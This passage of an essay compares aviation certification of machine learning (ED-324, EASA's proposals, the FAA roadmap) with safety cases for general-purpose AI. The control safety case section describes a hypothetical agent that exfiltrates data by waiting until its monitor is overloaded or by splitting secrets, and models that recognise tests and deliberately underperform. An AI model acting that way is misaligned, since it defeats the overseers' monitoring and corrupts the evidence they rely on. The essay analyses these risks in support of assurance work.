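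The draft also extends NASA's advice to check a network's weights after loading it, since the same weights can produce different outputs on a different computer. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that ED-324 has engineers write an exact description of the trained model, which for a network is a graph of its operations and the data passing between them. The flight software must then reproduce the trained model's behaviour. If it does, engineers need not repeat the checks from the end of the design phase. The paper warns that these objectives are open to interpretation, so two companies could satisfy them with very different evidence.

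The committee has missed its original publication date. In August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. Slides from June 2026 by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, give the end of 2026, and the committee's own page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a study, due in mid-2027, of what would be required for reinforcement learning, one of the main methods for training general-purpose agents. The first edition therefore does not cover such agents.

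### EASA's proposed rules

EASA is separately developing regulation, and in November 2025 it published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation, and neither proposal is in force.

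EASA classifies AI partly by how much authority people give it:

- At Level 1, AI assists a person, who makes the decisions.
- At Level 2, it can decide and act automatically while a person oversees it.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A runway detector that marks the runway on a pilot's display would probably be at Level 1, and one that steers the aircraft under the pilot's supervision at Level 2. NPA 2025-07 covers only these two levels. NASA's engineers limited the network's authority after building it, whereas in the NPA authority helps determine which rules apply. The levels are separate from the design assurance levels, because a system that only advises a pilot can still contribute to a serious accident.

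EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". In its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA asks whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and how the system alerts that person or lets them take over. This also mattered for the F-15 project, because a pilot can disengage a network only after noticing that something is wrong.

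The same paper keeps the NASA authors' concern with data and adds monitoring for drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA has been better at stating these objectives than at showing how to meet them. Its research project found that existing methods for checking whether data are complete and representative gave only fuzzy information.

### What EASA proposes for language models

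Language models are mostly outside the rules EASA proposed in NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI.

EASA has gone further in its concept papers, which are exploratory and not binding. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a third edition for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA's announcement does not mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA explicitly includes them. The essay describes a route for ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical their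 function may be and careful evaluation of their performance.

The essay is unsigned and second-hand, so it is weak evidence for the exact conditions, but what it describes would fit EASA's general approach. The draft covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. It excludes artificial general intelligence, which EASA, as quoted in the essay, places beyond "what can presently be certified". A language model that summarises maintenance records could therefore be acceptable, but an agent that accepts any request would have no defined context to evaluate.

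Several ideas in the draft, as the essay describes them, have close equivalents in the NASA guidance. EASA accepts that nobody can trace a network's behaviour to its requirements, and uses the operational design domain as a proxy. Engineers show that an output came from conditions the system was designed for, instead of showing which rule produced it. The proxy is weaker because a runway detector can still fail well inside its domain. Companies may also run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real data, as NASA did with the F-15 network in 1999. For some Level 3 systems, a separate oversight system would do the monitoring in place of a person, similar to the supervisory controller that Jacklin and colleagues wanted.

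Companies can use a language model more easily if it never becomes part of an aircraft. In its September paper, EASA proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. Suppose an engineer asks a model to write 200 test cases for a fuel gauge. A colleague would have to check each one against the requirements and look for important tests that are missing. Skimming the list would not count as full verification. A bad test case does no harm if the colleague finds it. This is another example of bounded authority, and it works with any model because the evidence concerns the test cases, not the model that wrote them.

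### The FAA's position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a regulation. Its main distinction is between "learned" AI, which is fixed when it enters service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Mackall and colleagues made the same distinction between pre-trained and online-learning networks. The FAA expects to be able to assure a learned system version by version, but thinks a learning system would need continuing assurance during operation.

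The FAA also wants to work incrementally, starting with low-risk uses and learning from experience, and to rely on industry standards where it can, so the delay to ARP6983 affects it as well. Another of its principles is to avoid personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. This principle also matters for testing, because an inspector who thinks of a network as a kind of co-pilot may be inclined to judge it like a pilot, with an exam and some supervised hours. A person who passes such an exam has a lot of common sense that the examiner didn't test, which a network may lack.

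### Three ways to argue that a general-purpose model is safe

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. A certification standard lists objectives that every developer must meet, but in a safety case the developer chooses how to argue that the system is safe, and reviewers look for weak points in the argument. This approach is useful when nobody knows which objectives a standard should list.

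*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that advanced AI is safe into a few types. In an inability argument, the developer shows that the model can't cause a given harm even if it tries or somebody wants it to. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of the harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and shows that it won't. The paper also describes a more distant possibility, in which people defer to AI advisers that have earned their trust.

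Inability is the simplest to argue because the argument requires no knowledge of what a model is inclined to do. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether models could get around oversight and reason about their own situation, two abilities they would need to deceive their developers and cause severe harm. None did well enough to cause concern. Such an argument stops holding as models improve, and this one may already have done so for the strongest models, which now often consider whether they are in a test.

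In May 2025, Anthropic similarly introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people make dangerous weapons. The company hadn't established that the model was dangerous, but it now had to rely on safeguards instead of arguing that the model was safe without them.

Arguments from trustworthiness depend most on the model behaving in use as it does in tests. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 combined evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals with evidence that it could not carry out complicated sabotage undetected. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Using both arguments was sensible because either could be wrong.

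### A control safety case, step by step

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) works through a control argument for a hypothetical language model agent that a company uses internally. The developer wants to show that the agent will not send sensitive information out of the company, even if it tries to. The table sets out the argument and the closest idea in the NASA guidance.

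| Step | What the developer does | Closest earlier idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the harm | Names the outcome to prevent, here the loss of sensitive information | Ordinary hazard analysis |
| Apply safeguards | Monitors the agent so that people can stop it | Bounded authority |
| Attack the safeguards | Has a red team build models that deliberately try to steal data in an imitation of the workplace | Mostly new |
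| Check the attackers | Shows that the red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data | New |
| Compare test and use | Shows that the safeguards will be at least as effective in real use | Data adequacy and realistic tests |
| Estimate the risk | Extrapolates cautiously to the probability of a theft | Confidence estimates |

The F-15 team also tested its own safeguards by inserting hardovers to see whether the monitors would disengage the network in time. Unlike a hardover, a capable agent might wait to act until the monitor is overloaded, or split a secret into pieces that each look harmless. The red team therefore has to search for the best attack, whereas NASA's engineers could work through a range of speeds and control surfaces.

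In a control evaluation, the red team makes the model attack, so good behaviour isn't the evidence. Test recognition matters here because a model that recognises the test could attack badly on purpose, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer therefore has to show that the red team brought out the model's full ability, and the NASA guidance doesn't help with this.

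A simple calculation shows how much the final estimate depends on what the company does after catching an attack. Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and the monitor catches them all. By the 3/n limit, the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such attempts. If it misses exactly 1% and an agent makes 100 attempts in use, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attempt, the agent can succeed only if its first attempt gets through, so its chance of success falls to 1% even though the monitor is the same. This figure depends on the red team's attacks being at least as good as the agent's own, so it doesn't apply if the agent finds a method that nobody tried.

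The sketch shows well how to connect test results to a decision, and it exposes assumptions that a list of benchmark scores would hide. Because the agent is hypothetical, the sketch does not show that any real agent would pass.

Unlike NASA's error bars, the estimate at the end concerns a whole deployment, and a reviewer must also judge how likely the argument itself is to be sound. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify this likelihood for an argument about cyberattacks. They found it difficult, but the attempt helped improve the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites both that work and aviation research by Pai, a co-author of the NASA memorandum, so the two fields have at least begun to draw on the same literature.

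### What the EU code of practice asks for

The EU's AI Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

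A common rough formula for the amount of computation in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion weights in use for each token and 33 trillion tokens, this gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Later training could push the total over the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. Like NASA's data-size rule, the threshold is based on counts of weights and examples, but its purpose is more defensible. It determines which developers have to provide extensive evidence, and nobody has to treat it as proof that a model performs well.

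Developers who sign the safety chapter commit to examining at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they have to evaluate the model, describe how harm could come about, estimate its likelihood and severity, and collect information after release. The evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and must bring out the model's abilities as fully as a determined misuser could. Developers normally have to involve independent external evaluators.

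The developer then reports to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, what the safety margin is, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that reviewers don't see only examples the developer picked. Together these steps come close to a safety case, though the code does not prescribe one.

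Like the code, NASA's guidance addresses representative tests and safety margins. It offers much less precedent for the code's requirements to fully elicit dangerous abilities, have outsiders evaluate a company's claims, and protect a model's weights from theft. Theft mattered less for the F-15 network because a stolen copy would have been of little use without the aircraft.

The code is weaker than aviation practice in defining acceptable risk. Aviation authorities set the assurance levels and the limits on failure, while developers who sign the code set their own criteria. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, but it has no table of failure rates to judge them against. It is hard to see how anyone could write one yet for a risk such as manipulation.

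### Is a deployed model ordinary software?

SAE International and EUROCAE say in their presentation that a machine learning model, once deployed, is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. There are good reasons for this position. A network with fixed weights is a deterministic program, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out, and certifiers must ultimately approve or reject it. If they excused a model from a requirement because it was AI, developers would have a reason to use AI where ordinary software would do.

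The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting error. A runway detector that finds 99.9% of runways is therefore correct if the requirement is 99.9%, and the yes-or-no decision about correctness rests on a statistical estimate. That can work for the detector, as long as engineers know what the requirement should be and have representative images. An agent that takes any request has no such requirement to meet, so calling it software does very little to establish whether it is correct.

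People who want new kinds of argument start from this problem. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) agrees that aviation's demand for traceable requirements breaks down for AI systems, but would apply that demand to the written instructions that govern them, such as the system prompt a company gives an agent. These instructions would have to state what counts as success, how to verify it, and which changes make the instructions out of date. Zietsman takes the last idea from aviation's rules for software tools, under which a change of environment cancels a tool's qualification unless the applicant shows the new environment is equivalent.

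That default would be valuable for language models, whose providers often change the model or its filters. But complete instructions don't ensure that the model follows them. Zietsman also reports that 37% of the governance documents in a companion study fell below a quality threshold, but that threshold comes from Zietsman's own framework, so the figure mostly measures how few people were already following the framework.

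Safety cases are a more ambitious kind of new argument, and a military aviation accident shows how they can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for so long. A proper safety case would have found the danger. An AI company that has already announced a release date has an even stronger reason to assume its model is safe, which is a good argument for giving outside reviewers the power to block the release.

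### Keeping learned components out of critical functions

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on the assurance of critical systems for decades, are more cautious. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard against its errors. Some people would go further and exclude learned components from critical functions altogether.

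Butler and Finelli's calculations support this caution, since nobody can test for a billion hours and analysis of deep networks does not supply the missing evidence. The level C limit in ARP6983 is a temporary version of the same policy. SAE and EUROCAE can therefore insist that a network is ordinary software and still exclude it from the most critical functions.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard often has to perceive the world too, which is the main practical obstacle. A self-driving car's guard needs to know where the other cars are, and may need a neural network to find them. The runway detector's guard can often use satellite navigation instead, but no simple guard can evaluate an agent's code or medical advice.

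Excluding learned components can also make aircraft less safe if the alternative is worse. EASA recognises that some AI may reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods can't. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft concept paper would let a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit qualify at one assurance level lower than usual if a special board approved. But EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failure conditions. These include losing control of a damaged aircraft, the emergency for which NASA put a learning network on the F-15.
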